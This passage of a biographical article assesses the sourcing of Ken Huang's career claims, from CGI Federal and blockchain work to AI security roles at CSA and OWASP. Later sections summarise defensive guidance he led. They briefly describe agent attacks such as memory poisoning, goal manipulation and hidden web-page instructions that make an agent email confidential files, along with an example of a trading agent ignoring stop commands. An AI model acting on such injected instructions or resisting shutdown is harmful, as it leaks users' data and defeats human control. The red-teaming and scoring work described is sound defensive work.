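# Ken Huang's career: from enterprise security and blockchain to AI security

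## Who is Ken Huang, and what did he do before blockchain?

Ken Huang (黄连金) is a security practitioner and author who runs the training and consulting firm DistributedApps.ai and holds volunteer leadership posts in AI security at the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP. He came to AI security late, after working in banking software, in security for a US government contractor, and for several years in blockchain. Volunteers like him write much of the free guidance on securing AI systems. Most accounts of his career repeat biographies that he appears to have supplied himself.

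The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit that publishes security guidance, most of it written by volunteer working groups. Its organisation for Greater China, CSA GCR, has its own working groups and publications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free guidance on software security, and OWASP (2010) described almost everyone associated with it, including its board, as a volunteer. A working group co-chair at such a body jointly leads the people who draft a document, but is not an executive of the organisation. Huang's biographies also refer repeatedly to Web3 and agentic AI. Web3 means applications built on blockchains, in which users hold assets and identities through cryptographic keys. Agentic AI means AI systems that plan and act through software tools with limited human direction.

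### Which Ken Huang

Several researchers share the name Ken Huang, and bibliographies mix them up. The computer science bibliography dblp has a single entry, *Ken Huang*, that lists a 1987 article on simulator performance, two unrelated publications from 2008 and nineteen AI preprints from 2025. One of the 2008 publications is a poster from the IT company CGI, where the subject of this biography worked. The other, Huang and Quaddus (2008), *An Analysis of IT Expectation Across Different Strategic Context of Innovation*, is by a different Ken Huang, whose address is given as Feng Chia University in Taiwan. The 1987 article is almost certainly by a third, since the subject of this biography was then a graduate student in Xi'an.

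His Chinese name strengthens the match. CSA GCR (2021), a report on a digital finance conference in Seoul, lists 黄连金, head of CSA GCR's blockchain security working group, as an online speaker and prints a speech that begins "Hello everyone, my name is Ken Huang". An author biography from the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists Ken Huang as chair of the same working group and head of DistributedApps. His University of San Francisco faculty page, *Ken Huang*, links DistributedApps to an earlier career at CGI Federal, the American subsidiary of CGI. Each link relies on a specific position as well as the name, so a mix-up is unlikely.

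The biographies are not independent of one another, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. The phrase "prolific author and renowned expert in AI and Web3" appears on the faculty page, on a conference page from the professional body ISC2, and in Stackforce's *Ken Huang*, a career profile on a recruitment site. The Stackforce profile has by far the most detail about his early jobs. Parts of it are in the first person ("I have spoken at some of IT security conferences"), so Huang evidently wrote those parts. Agreement between these pages mostly shows that he has described himself consistently, and they do not always agree.

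### Education

The University of San Francisco page lists a BS in mathematics from Zhejiang Normal University in 1984, an MS in computer science from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1988, and an MBA in finance from the University of Lausanne, in Switzerland, in 1995.

Huang's Stackforce profile lists an unfinished PhD in computer science at Lausanne, from October 1992 to January 1996. It doesn't mention an MBA or Zhejiang. The Xi'an entry reads "Graduate Study", from 1986 to 1988, and names no degree. Unlike the faculty page, the profile includes an executive cybersecurity programme at the Harvard Kennedy School from 2020 to 2021. *Ken Huang* on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists the same Harvard programme and unfinished doctorate, but its wording is so close to the Stackforce profile's that it is hardly independent confirmation.

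The two accounts of Huang's studies in Xi'an are broadly consistent, but those of Lausanne disagree on his subject, his level of study and whether he finished. The dates overlap, so he could in principle have done both programmes, but neither account mentions both. Settling this would require Lausanne's own registers.

### Banking software, and a merger

Huang's earliest job in either record began in 1997, when he joined American Management Systems (AMS), an IT consulting firm in Fairfax, Virginia. AMS sold software to banks, including cash management and trade finance systems, according to American Banker's *AMS Deal with CGI Meets Client Demand for Scale*. Huang worked on the lending side. His Stackforce entry lists ACAPS, for processing loan applications; CACS, for collecting debts; and Strata, for deciding whether to lend. He describes rising from system analyst to principal architect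 or team leader, and does not mention security.

He may have had jobs before that. An undated biography on the old wiki of the volunteer group OWASP, *User:Ken Huang*, lists more than 24 years' experience in application development and security. Because it describes him as a current CGI Federal employee and he had left CGI by 2016, the count must start in 1992 or earlier. Neither the faculty page nor the profile names an employer from that time.

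The faculty page lists one job for the whole period from 1997 to 2016, "Director of Consulting, CGI Federal", and doesn't mention AMS. The likely explanation is that CGI took over AMS. In March 2004 Montreal-based CGI (2004) agreed to buy AMS for US$858 million and to brand the combined American business CGI-AMS. Nextgov's *AMS stages its disappearing act* (2004) reported that the companies were treating the deal as a merger and planned to continue AMS's business, although another contractor, CACI, was to take the defence and intelligence operations for $415 million. On 3 May CGI (2004) announced that AMS had become its wholly owned subsidiary. An AMS employee who stayed on would have become a CGI employee without changing jobs, and might reasonably date the CGI job from 1997.

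That explanation works only if Huang stayed on after CGI bought AMS, and his own profile doesn't show whether he did. On Stackforce, the AMS job ends in January 2004, two months before the companies announced the deal, and the first CGI job begins in January 2007. Many of the profile's dates fall in January, perhaps because someone entered only the year, so he could have been at AMS when the merger closed. But the profile lists nothing for the three years that follow. The purchase explains how a CGI entry could start in 1997, but it doesn't show that he worked there without a break, and the director's title belongs to the later years. The sources also differ slightly on when he left, with the profile giving December 2015 and the faculty page 2016.

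### Security work at CGI

Huang's profile lists him as director of security engineering from January 2007, responsible for building a team for application security, which means finding and fixing flaws in software before attackers use them. He also worked on encryption and on identity and access management, which controls who can log in to a system and what they can do there. In February 2010 he also became director of cloud security. His duties included bringing CGI Federal's private cloud into line with FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. According to his OWASP biography, he also led the development of the company's "Security Testing and Evaluation" service and wrote its method for identity management.

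Huang has held the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) since 2007, according to the Akademibokhandeln biography. It is a general qualification that requires an examination and several years of relevant work. ISC2, which issues it, puts the letters after his name on *Ken Huang*, a speaker page for one of its events. The page is good evidence that he holds the certificate, but it doesn't confirm the year.

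The best outside evidence of what Huang did in this period is a poster. The preliminary programme for IFCA's *Financial Cryptography and Data Security 2008*, an academic conference in Cozumel, Mexico, lists a poster by "Ken Huang and Paul Douthit, CGI" on the evening of 29 January 2008, and dblp records a two-page abstract in the proceedings. The poster dealt with the security standard that the big payment card brands impose on any business that handles card data. Compliance is expensive, and Huang and Douthit argued that the cheapest way to achieve it was to run a security test before paying for the formal audit. This was practical advice, but it also encouraged businesses to buy the kind of service that Huang's team sold. Huang and Douthit set out five phases: planning, choice of methods and tools, testing and reporting, correction, and retesting. They preferred to let testers read the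 code and configuration files rather than attack the system without inside knowledge, and they warned that automated tools catch only a small part of the flaws.

His Stackforce profile lists the poster among nine "Speaking Engagements and Publications", and the other eight have weaker support. Two are talks at the New York State Cyber Security Conference: one in 2008 with James Hewitt on testing web applications, and one in 2010 on the weaknesses of Web 2.0 sites. An announcement for *The 11th Annual New York State Cyber Security Conference* (2008) places it at the Empire State Plaza in Albany on 4 and 5 June, which fits his entry but does not establish that he spoke. The OWASP biography mentions the same conference series, probably on his own word. The rest of the list includes contingency planning conferences in 2007 and 2008 and a Defense Department conference on cybercrime in 2011. These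 engagements are all plausible for someone in his job, but they rest on his own account.

### Three government projects

According to the profile, Huang worked on three large public projects between 2011 and 2015 while keeping his director positions. He was chief security architect on two of them.

A security architect decides how the parts of a system will protect the data passing through them. On an online health insurance exchange, for example, where people compare policies and apply for subsidies, an applicant enters an income, the exchange checks it against tax records, and an insurer receives the enrolment. For each of those connections, the architect specifies how the person or machine at the other end proves its identity, what it may read or change, and how the system encrypts the data in transit and in storage. Developers then build to that design. Other specialists review the code,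 attack the finished software to find weaknesses, and "harden" the servers by removing accounts and services the system does not need. The architect oversees much of this work and helps write the resulting documents, chiefly a security plan, a risk assessment and a disaster recovery plan. On a federal system, these go to an official who must sign an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining risk, before the agency may switch the system on.

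According to Stackforce, Huang led CGI Federal's security architects from October 2011 to October 2012 in their dealings with the Internal Revenue Service and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge of the federal marketplace. He calls the marketplace the "Obama Care Project" and lists hardening, code review, application testing, the security plan, disaster recovery and risk assessment among the activities he oversaw. The goal he names is an initial authority to operate for the "Essential Health Benefit benchmark", the part of the system concerned with the minimum cover that insurance plans must offer in each state. That approval would apply to one early component, not the whole marketplace.

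He then held the same title on the Massachusetts health exchange from October 2012 to May 2014. He defined the overall security approach, reviewed the architecture with the state's staff and gathered security requirements from the other teams. The federal and Massachusetts exchanges both opened in October 2013 with serious technical failures. By his own dates, Huang had left the federal project a year earlier but was still working on the Massachusetts exchange when it opened. His own profile is the only evidence for either job, and nothing in the records of his career connects him with the failures of either site.

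The third project was CGI's bid on Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a Department of Homeland Security programme. Huang was technical architect lead for the bid from April 2014 to December 2015, and he writes that he "Helped to win the Award of $530 million". The dollar figure makes this project easier to check than the others.

CDM helps federal agencies continuously monitor their networks for weaknesses. In *Testimony of Gregg T. Mossburg*, Mossburg (2018) described its phases to a House subcommittee on behalf of CGI Federal. The first, from January 2013, catalogued the hardware and software on each network so that agencies could patch and scan it. The second, from June 2016, covered network users and their credentials. The third was to cover network activity, including inspecting software code, and the fourth was to cover data protection. The suppliers Huang says he worked with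 make sense for such a bid, since Rapid7 sells vulnerability scanners, CyberArk controls privileged accounts, Veracode tests code, and Splunk collects and searches logs.

CGI (2018) did announce a six-year, $530 million order, but on 30 July 2018, more than two and a half years after Huang's job ended. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the order covered a group of agencies that included the Departments of Commerce, Justice, Labor and State. It came under DEFEND, a new purchasing scheme that had replaced the government's previous agreement for buying CDM services. Huang can hardly have known the figure in 2015, so he must have written or revised that line of the profile after the award.

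CGI had won an earlier CDM order that better matches Huang's work in 2014 and 2015. Defense Daily's *GSA Awards CGI $102 Million CDM Phase 2 Cyber Task Order* put its value at $102 million over two years, for managing user credentials at 26 agencies under the older agreement. Zakowicz (2023), testifying for CGI Federal, dated the company's original CDM contract to 2016. A bid that Huang helped to prepare could well have led to that order, and CGI presented the 2018 contract as an extension of the same credential work. He may therefore have contributed to the start of a business that later brought in $530 million. His profile claims a more direct link, which neither CGI's announcement nor the testimony supports. Huang had long since taken a post at Huawei and moved into blockchain by the time CGI won the larger order.

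## How did he move into blockchain, and what is DistributedApps?

According to his Stackforce profile, Huang moved into blockchain in January 2016, the month after he left CGI. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies and update by shared rules, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. The profile lists him as "Chief Blockchain Scientist (VP Level)" at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from then until December 2017. "VP Level" probably refers to his grade and doesn't mean he was one of the company's vice-presidents.

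Huang's own profile is the only evidence for the Huawei job. His University of San Francisco faculty page lists CGI Federal until 2016 and DistributedApps from 2018, leaving a gap roughly where Huawei would fall. The gap makes the job plausible but doesn't confirm it. The Akademibokhandeln biography mentions Huawei only among the places that had invited him to speak. Web searches in Chinese and English found no Huawei page, conference programme or press report that gives him the title, though Chinese news archives might hold one.

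The evidence for his blockchain work is stronger from 2018 onward. In May of that year, China Machine Press published a guide to blockchain security that his profile lists as his.

### The Chinese Institute of Electronics

On 25 February 2019 the Chinese Institute of Electronics, a scientific society that also advises the government, published *区块链与其他技术融合的趋势与挑战*, a briefing on combining blockchain with other technologies. The last page names Huang as its author, although the editor's note presents the findings as the institute's own.

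The briefing groups seven technologies under the abbreviation ABCDSIS: AI, blockchain, cloud computing, digital transformation, security, the internet of things and decentralised storage. It begins with AI, which could, for example, assess risk in supply-chain finance and pass the results to a blockchain application. The blockchain would store a short digital fingerprint of the AI algorithm so that anyone could check whether the algorithm had changed. The briefing also proposes using blockchains to share training data and spare computing power. Its recurring example is NuChain, a Canadian project that planned to reward computers for supplying useful data or better algorithms.

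Huang was writing about AI almost four years before ChatGPT's release. AI was not yet his main subject, since the briefing treats it as one of several technologies that could make blockchain more useful to ordinary businesses.

An author biography from the Indian publisher BPB Online also calls him an "expert member" of the institute's blockchain committee. That fits the dates given by the Chinese Institute of Electronics (2024), which set up its blockchain branch in November 2018, three months before the briefing, with a committee of 66. A second committee took over in September 2023, and membership grew to 112. The institute's account doesn't list the ordinary members, so the biography is the only evidence here of his membership.

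### The blockchain security working group

Huang's post at CSA GCR is his best documented from these years because the organisation's own publications describe it. CSA GCR formed a blockchain security working group in February 2020 with Huang as its head, according to the acknowledgements in a white paper on blockchain applications (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The group had more than 100 experts from over 60 organisations, including Peking University, the World Bank, Tencent, Huawei and the accounting firms PwC and EY.

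CSA GCR's member handbook, *会员手册* (2021), helps explain how a volunteer group could attract so many people. Companies that pay an annual fee to join the alliance may send experts to its working groups. Each expert can join at most two groups, and the employer's name appears on the documents the expert helps write.

Nine project teams worked under Huang, each with its own leader. Each team covered a different part of a blockchain system that an attacker might target or a criminal might misuse.

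| Team | Subject | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Network layer | Connections between the computers that hold the ledger | Zhu Liehuang, Beijing Institute of Technology |
| Data layer | The stored records and their privacy | Chen Jing, Wuhan University |
| Consensus algorithms | Rules by which the computers agree on the next entry | Chen Zhong, Peking University |
| Smart contracts | Programs on a blockchain that move assets automatically | Guo Yu, SECBIT Labs |
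| Distributed applications | Services built on smart contracts | Zhang Zhijun, World Bank |
| Digital wallets | Tools that hold users' cryptographic keys | Zhao Wei, Knownsec |
| Exchanges | Businesses where customers trade digital currencies | Tan Xiaosheng, Saibo Yingjie |
| Decentralised identity | Digital identities that users control themselves | Chu Xiahu, Metaverse DNA |
| Anti-money-laundering | Tracing and blocking criminal funds | Deng Yongkai, Lingshi Technology |

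The CSA's global organisation had a separate blockchain group. The CSA's *Blockchain/Distributed Ledger* page lists Ashish Mehta as a co-chair, and its *Research Working Groups* page now marks the group as inactive.

### What the group published

Huang wrote for the group as well as running it. He is an original co-author of two of its white papers, one on the security of exchanges (Deng, Huang and Tan, 2020) and one on money laundering (Deng, Huang and Liu, 2020). The group also published a white paper on smart contracts.

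The money-laundering paper, about a dozen pages long, explains how to trace digital currency. Bitcoin transactions are public, so an exchange that receives coins can follow them back from one address to the next. It can rate each address by who appears to own it, what people report about it online, how much it has traded and whether its activity looks suspicious, such as gathering money from many accounts and sending it out in one payment. Criminals try to break the trail by pooling their coins with other people's or using currencies that conceal the sender.

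Deng, Huang and Liu illustrate this with a case from July 2020, when hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other well-known people. The hackers received 13 bitcoins at two addresses and used more than 100 others to launder the money. A small part reached Coinbase, an exchange that checks its customers' identities, and according to press reports, Coinbase's records led the FBI to the suspects.

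The white paper on applications is much longer, at more than 40 pages. It deals mainly with decentralised finance (DeFi), in which smart contracts do the work of banks, exchanges and insurers. A flaw in such a contract can cost users money within minutes, and one of the paper's cases shows that the flaw can be very small.

On 5 August 2020 an attacker took about $370,000 from Opyn, a service for trading options on ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Each option gave its holder the right to sell one ether for $330, and the seller of the option had to deposit enough money to pay for it. A holder could exercise options against several sellers in one transaction. For each seller, Opyn's contract checked that the ether sent with the transaction matched the amount due, but it didn't subtract ether it had already counted for another seller. The attacker sent 75 ether once and used it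 twice, first against options the attacker had issued and then against another seller's. The attacker got back a deposit of $24,750 and also took the other seller's $24,750.

That analysis came from PeckShield, a blockchain security firm. Much of the white paper compiles other people's investigations. It also includes a study by Knownsec of a contract that trapped its users' money, and a translated report by the economist Peter Zeitz on a weakness in Curve, a DeFi exchange. The paper lists its eight contributors alphabetically, so it is unclear which parts Huang wrote. It twice recommends the 2018 guide from China Machine Press.

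The handbook announced that further work in 2021 would cover quantum computing, consensus algorithms and the security of blockchain data. CSA GCR (2023) published a white paper on data security and privacy, with design advice and a testing guide.

### Titles, a talk and an award

The Stackforce profile lists Huang under a more senior title at CSA GCR, "VP of Research", from January 2018. The line beneath the title names the blockchain security working group, which was formed two years later. CSA GCR's own publications from 2020 and early 2021 call him head of the working group. Its 2021 handbook names Yale Li as both chairman of CSA GCR and head of its research institute, and mentions no vice-president of research. The handbook is a recruitment brochure for members and names few officers, so Huang could have held the title without being listed. He could also have received the title later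 and dated it from his first contact with the organisation.

It is unclear how Huang and Li met. Li had been Huawei's chief cybersecurity expert and held a professorship at Xi'an Jiaotong University, where Huang had studied, so they may have met through Huawei or the university.

In January 2021, Huang spoke to the Seoul conference about ten characteristics of a good DeFi project, addressing investors as well as developers. In the transcript that CSA GCR published, he calls himself "the chairperson of the Cloud Security Alliance in the Greater China Region", which was Li's post. The introduction on the same page gives Huang's correct title, which he probably shortened while speaking.

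According to the BPB Online biography, Huang received the "Blockchain 60" Figure Award the same year from the blockchain committee of a Chinese university alliance for AI and big data. The biography is the only evidence for the award and does not describe how the committee chose the winners.

### DistributedApps

Huang's volunteer work was unpaid, so after 2017 he probably earned his living through his own firm, DistributedApps, also written DistributedApps.ai. The name suits the field he had just entered, where a distributed application is one whose core logic runs on a blockchain.

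The two main accounts of Huang's career differ on when he became chief executive of DistributedApps. The University of San Francisco page gives 2018, and the Stackforce profile gives January 2022. Between Huawei and 2022, the profile lists only his CSA GCR title and work on books. With no other employer listed, he might well have started trading as a consultant in 2018 and set up a formal company later. That would reconcile the dates, but nothing documents either step.

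His publications from the period do not support the earlier date. The 2019 briefing names him but no company. The white paper on applications credits Knownsec and Wuhan University as contributing organisations but not DistributedApps, even though Huang was a contributor. CSA GCR's report on the Seoul conference introduces him only by his working-group post. He may have preferred to appear as a volunteer, but the company's name appears only in later or undated biographies.

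Web searches find neither a working company website nor a company registration, which would show when the business became a legal entity. The Stackforce profile places the firm in Fairfax County, Virginia, so the state's corporate register is the obvious place to check, although he could have registered it elsewhere.

The biographies show how he changed his description of the business. The Akademibokhandeln biography that calls it DistributedApps describes cybersecurity consulting on blockchain and AI for start-ups around the world. This was a natural extension of his work at CGI, with start-ups as clients instead of government agencies. Another Akademibokhandeln biography, for a 2023 book, calls the business DistributedApps.ai but describes it in almost the same way. The bookseller Alibris describes it as "Web3 and AI consulting", and BPB Online calls it an "AI and Web3 consulting and education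 company", with AI now first and education added.

By 2025, blockchain had disappeared from the company's description. The University of San Francisco page describes a firm "specializing in generative AI-related training and consulting", meaning AI that produces text, images or code. The ISC2 speaker page has nearly the same wording and uses both versions of the company's name, so both evidently refer to one business. Booksellers leave old biographies online for years, so the exact order of the changes is uncertain, but the general shift from blockchain to AI is clear enough.

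The size of the business is unknown. None of these biographies gives a revenue figure or names a client or any employee other than Huang. The BPB Online biography comes closest to a client list. It says that institutions including Stanford, Tsinghua University, China Pacific Insurance and the World Bank had invited him "to provide speaking and consulting services", but it does not separate the talks from the consulting or say whether any of the work went through the company. This evidence is consistent with a one-person consultancy but does not rule out a larger firm.

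DistributedApps.ai also published Huang's *The Handbook for Chief AI Officers* in 2024. Huang is the company's chief executive and also uses the title of chief AI officer.

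## What has he led at the Cloud Security Alliance, OWASP and other bodies?

Huang has co-chaired AI working groups at the CSA since late 2023 or soon after, and he leads two AI projects at OWASP. Both organisations name him in their own publications, so these roles are much easier to confirm than his years at CGI or Huawei. The evidence is weaker for his part in OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications and for his work with the World Digital Technology Academy and the US standards agency NIST.

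### The CSA's AI working groups

Huang's biographies usually describe him as co-chair of the Cloud Security Alliance's "AI Safety Working Groups", starting in 2023. When the Alliance gave him a volunteer award in November 2024, it named two groups he co-chaired (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024). The AI Organizational Responsibilities group works out who in a company should do what to keep its AI systems secure. The AI Controls group writes the safeguards that companies should put in place.

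The responsibilities group probably began work in late 2023, because its Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) page, *AI Organizational Responsibilities*, has a calendar entry for fortnightly meetings from 20 November that year. In April 2025 the page listed two CSA employees, Alex Kaluza and Sean Heide, as the group's leaders and no volunteers. But the group's first white paper, *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (Huang and Huang, 2024), lists Ken Huang as a lead author with Jerry Huang and as one of four co-chairs. A CSA article about the draft also calls him co-chair, so the page was incomplete.

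The Cloud Security Alliance's page for the controls group, *AI Controls Framework*, does list him, as does *AI Safety Working Group*, its page for a broader group with six co-chairs. The CSA now marks the responsibilities group as inactive. Chris Kirschke, another co-chair of the responsibilities group, also helps lead the broader group, so the CSA may have merged the two groups. Huang's biography on the broader group's page still mentions only his two older posts, presumably because nobody has updated it.

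| Group | Co-chairs alongside Huang | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Organizational Responsibilities | Nick Hamilton, Chris Kirschke, Sean Wright | 2024 |
| AI Organizational Responsibilities | Nick Hamilton | May 2025 |
| AI Controls Framework | Betina Tagle, Faisal Khan | April 2026 |
| AI Safety Working Group | Roupe Sahans, Abdul Sattar, Chantal Spleiss, Chris Kirschke, Dan Tisher | November 2026 |

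### Three papers on who is responsible for what

The responsibilities group published three white papers on how companies should divide the work of securing AI. Huang was a lead author of all three.

The first covers data, models and the handling of security flaws. Huang and Huang adapt the cloud computing idea that the supplier and the customer each secure part of a service. If a company subscribes to a finished AI application, the supplier looks after the underlying systems and the customer mainly needs to configure the application properly. If the company only rents computing power, it has to secure the model, the training data and everything it runs on that computing power.

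The paper then discusses individual tasks, such as checking that people consented to the use of their data, limiting who can query a model, and keeping an older version ready in case a new one fails. For each task, it covers how to measure success, who does the work and who answers for it, how to monitor the results, and who should have access. Huang described doing similar work on the health insurance exchanges.

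The second paper came out on 22 October 2024. The Cloud Security Alliance (2024) announced it as a guide to risk management, governance, staff training and "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. The third, on AI tools and applications, followed on 28 January 2025, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Organizational Responsibilities* (2025). In its press release, the alliance again quotes Huang as co-chair and a lead author.

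### The red teaming guide and the controls matrix

Huang's most prominent credit at the Cloud Security Alliance is as the only lead author of its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, released on 28 May 2025. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

According to a copy on the website of CSA GCR, the guide began as an internal research project at DistributedApps.ai. Huang had created a public list of the main threats to AI agents, building on research started by Vishwas Manral of the security company Precize, and the project turned that list into practical tests. The CSA's responsibilities group and the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, then took it on together. About 50 people contributed or reviewed drafts. This is the clearest documented link between Huang's company and his volunteer work, and one of the few signs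 of what the company does besides training and consulting.

The guide is for experienced security testers and explains why an agent needs different tests from a chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot to summarise research on quantum computing, the worst outcome is usually bad or harmful text. An agent told to watch for a breakthrough would search databases, store what it found, check again later and send an alert. An attacker could interfere at any of those steps, for example by planting false information in the agent's memory or taking over its permission to use a database.

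The tests fall into twelve categories. Some adapt familiar attacks, such as tampering with outside software an agent depends on. Others are more specific to agents, such as changing an agent's goals, exploiting its tendency to make things up, or using one compromised agent to attack others. The guide also covers agents whose actions leave too little trace for investigators to follow. It deliberately covers only how to find weaknesses and refers readers elsewhere for advice on fixing them.

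The controls group's main product is the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of "control objectives", each describing what a safeguard should achieve. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 has 247 objectives in 18 areas and comes with materials for assessing and auditing a company against them. Huang said in an interview with ITSPmagazine, while the work was under way, that he led the part on auditing guidelines. The group has had at least six co-chairs, and its page does not list their individual contributions.

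### MAESTRO, an award and a fellowship

Huang introduced MAESTRO, a method for anticipating attacks on systems of AI agents, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the CSA's blog on 6 February 2025. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying AI model up to the marketplace where agents deal with users, and lists the likely threats to each.

In November 2024, Huang received the Juanita Koilpillai Award for volunteers, which went to four people that year. The CSA's announcement is good evidence for the award and for his two posts. The rest of its paragraph about him reads like his other biographies, down to the phrase "acclaimed author of eight books on AI and Web3", so it adds little support for claims about his work outside the CSA.

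His fellowship is less certain. The byline of the MAESTRO post has him as a "CSA Fellow", and a 2025 speaker page from the events company Terrapinn lists him as a "Research Fellow". The award announcement doesn't mention a fellowship, so if he has one, he probably received it between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Fellowship* describes the title of research fellow as the CSA's highest honour for research volunteers. Candidates need 100 hours of volunteering, a substantial contribution to a published document and two references, one of them from a CSA employee. Every fellow is supposed to get a permanent profile in the CSA's directory. In November 2025, nine months after the MAESTRO post, the directory listed several of Huang's collaborators, including Manral and Sahans, but not Huang.

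An oversight in the directory is more likely than a false claim, because he had easily done enough work to qualify and the CSA itself published the title under his name. But authors often write their own bylines, and the directory is the CSA's formal list, so the fellowship still needs confirmation from the CSA.

There is no sign that Huang has a post in the CSAI Foundation, the separate non-profit for AI security that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched on 23 March 2026. The launch announcement doesn't mention him, and the foundation's page, *Advancing the frontier of AI security & safety*, describes its programmes and committees without giving him a role. The foundation grew out of the CSA's AI safety work, but his position at the CSA doesn't automatically carry over.

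### OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It is the best known of the AI projects in Huang's biographies, but his role in it is less clear than his role in the others.

The biographies disagree on how much he did. Terrapinn and the CSA's award announcement call him a "core contributor". A profile from the security company Snyk calls him a "coauthor", which suggests he wrote part of the list. OWASP (2023) credited version 1.1, published on 16 October 2023, to a team of nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active contributors. With so many people involved, Huang quite plausibly contributed. "Coauthor" is a stronger claim, and these biographies don't identify any entry he wrote. The project's contributor list could show whether he took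 part, but probably not how much of the text was his.

Huang gives January 2023 as his start date, which is too early. OWASP (2023) announced the project on 23 May 2023 and said its board had "just approved" it. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the founder recalls starting to research the subject that spring and asking ChatGPT to draft a first version of the list. Huang may have been working on AI security by himself in January, but not on this project. As with several of his earlier jobs, he may have entered only the year.

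OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 1 September 2026, the first to weigh the experts' ranking against data on real incidents. "Excessive agency", giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, is now third. The biographies' claims predate this edition and don't show that Huang worked on it.

### AIVSS

Huang's role is much clearer in AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for security risks in AI agents. OWASP's website lists him as the project lead. In his own newsletter, *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang names four co-leads: himself; Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity; Vineeth Sai Narajala of Amazon Web Services; and Bhavya Gupta, an information security officer at Stanford University. Terrapinn calls Huang "Chair" and Snyk calls him "Co-Chair", apparently for the same post.

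AIVSS adjusts a software flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 severity scale that security teams normally use, to reflect what an AI agent could do with the flaw. CVSS was designed for conventional software and takes little account of how freely a program can act. A hidden instruction in a web page might make a chatbot give a silly answer, but the same instruction could make an agent with access to email send confidential files to a stranger. An assessor using AIVSS starts with the CVSS score and then rates the agent on ten "risk amplification factors", such as its autonomy and its use of tools. The more of these features an agent has, the more they can raise the score. The calculation also includes a multiplier for the threat level and a factor for any existing defences.

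The ratings depend on judgement, and the document includes a warning about their statistics. An assessor can judge one agent to be more autonomous than another, but not exactly twice as autonomous, so arithmetic on the ratings can look more precise than it is. AIVSS scores are more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first than for measuring absolute danger.

The first public release, version 0.5, took ten months and more than 100 contributors from 15 countries, according to Huang. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It came out on 19 March 2026, just before the RSA security conference in San Francisco. The project published it jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and supplied a table matching the two systems.

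Version 0.8 is about 100 pages long. In the first half, OWASP describes ten core risks in order of severity, as judged by experts, and in the second half it explains the scoring method and scores each risk. The top risk is the misuse of tools. In one example, an attacker registers a fake storage service with a name similar to a real one, and the agent sends it private data. In another, a financial agent misreads an instruction, starts making unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop. Staff have to cut its network connection because nobody built an independent off switch.

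Much of this continues Huang's work at the CSA. Four of the ten risks have the same names as categories in the red teaming guide, and several others are close. The document also uses MAESTRO's seven layers to show where in a system each risk arises, and the references for the first risk include three works that Huang co-wrote. The same few people therefore shaped guidance at both organisations. This keeps the terminology consistent, but it also means that the two organisations do not provide independent support for the categories they share.

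AIVSS has more than 50 founding members, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and NIST. Its "Distinguished Review Board" includes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency. Huang and his co-leads were therefore able to attract senior people, but the members' employers don't necessarily endorse or use the scores.

### The Agentic Skills Top 10

Huang also leads OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10 project, a newer list of security risks. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that an agent uses to do a particular job. Users may install skills written by strangers, so a malicious skill can give an attacker access to everything the agent can reach.

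OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool*, a page on the project's website, names six co-leads: Hammad Atta, Fabio Cerullo, Aonan Guan, Bhavya Gupta, Iftach Orr and Akram Sheriff. It includes Niv Hoffman among the current leaders. The page also lists the founding members and review board of AIVSS, which Gupta co-leads too.

The page offers a ten-question assessment of an agent's skills. The page was still unfinished in July 2026 and contained the website template's placeholder text, "Put whatever you like here". Huang's title is well documented, but the page doesn't show how many organisations use the list.

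### The World Digital Technology Academy and NIST

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) has a working group called "AI STR", and several biographies name Huang as one of its co-chairs. The biography from AI Cloud Governance describes the academy as "under UN Framework". That phrase could refer to a United Nations agency or to an independent body that follows UN goals or takes part in UN events, and it doesn't show that the UN appointed him. The biographies don't include details of the academy's relationship with the UN, the dates of his post, the names of his fellow co-chairs or any testing standard that the group issued under his leadership. Those details would have to come from the academy's own publications, and the UN would have to confirm any connection.

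Huang took part in the Generative AI Public Working Group at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but did not hold a leadership post. NIST set up the group in 2023 to bring in outside volunteers while it developed guidance on generative AI. Joining such a group does not make someone a NIST employee or adviser, and members differ widely in how much they do.

The biographies describe the same involvement in increasingly strong terms. Terrapinn mentions his "participation", AI Cloud Governance refers to his "active involvement", the CSA's award announcement says he was "heavily involved", and Snyk calls him a "core contributor". None of them names a passage he drafted or a meeting he led, so "participation" is the safest description.

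According to the award announcement, he also gives feedback on NIST publications such as SP 800-226, a guide to differential privacy, which is a way of publishing statistics without exposing the individuals in the data. NIST routinely invites public comments on its drafts, so this too shows interest in the agency's work but not a formal position there.

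## What has he published and taught, and what does he do now?

Huang has written or edited eleven books for outside publishers since 2018, and his own company has published several more. The first was about blockchain security, and the latest is about securing AI agents. He also teaches, writes a newsletter and speaks at industry events.

### Books on blockchain and Web3

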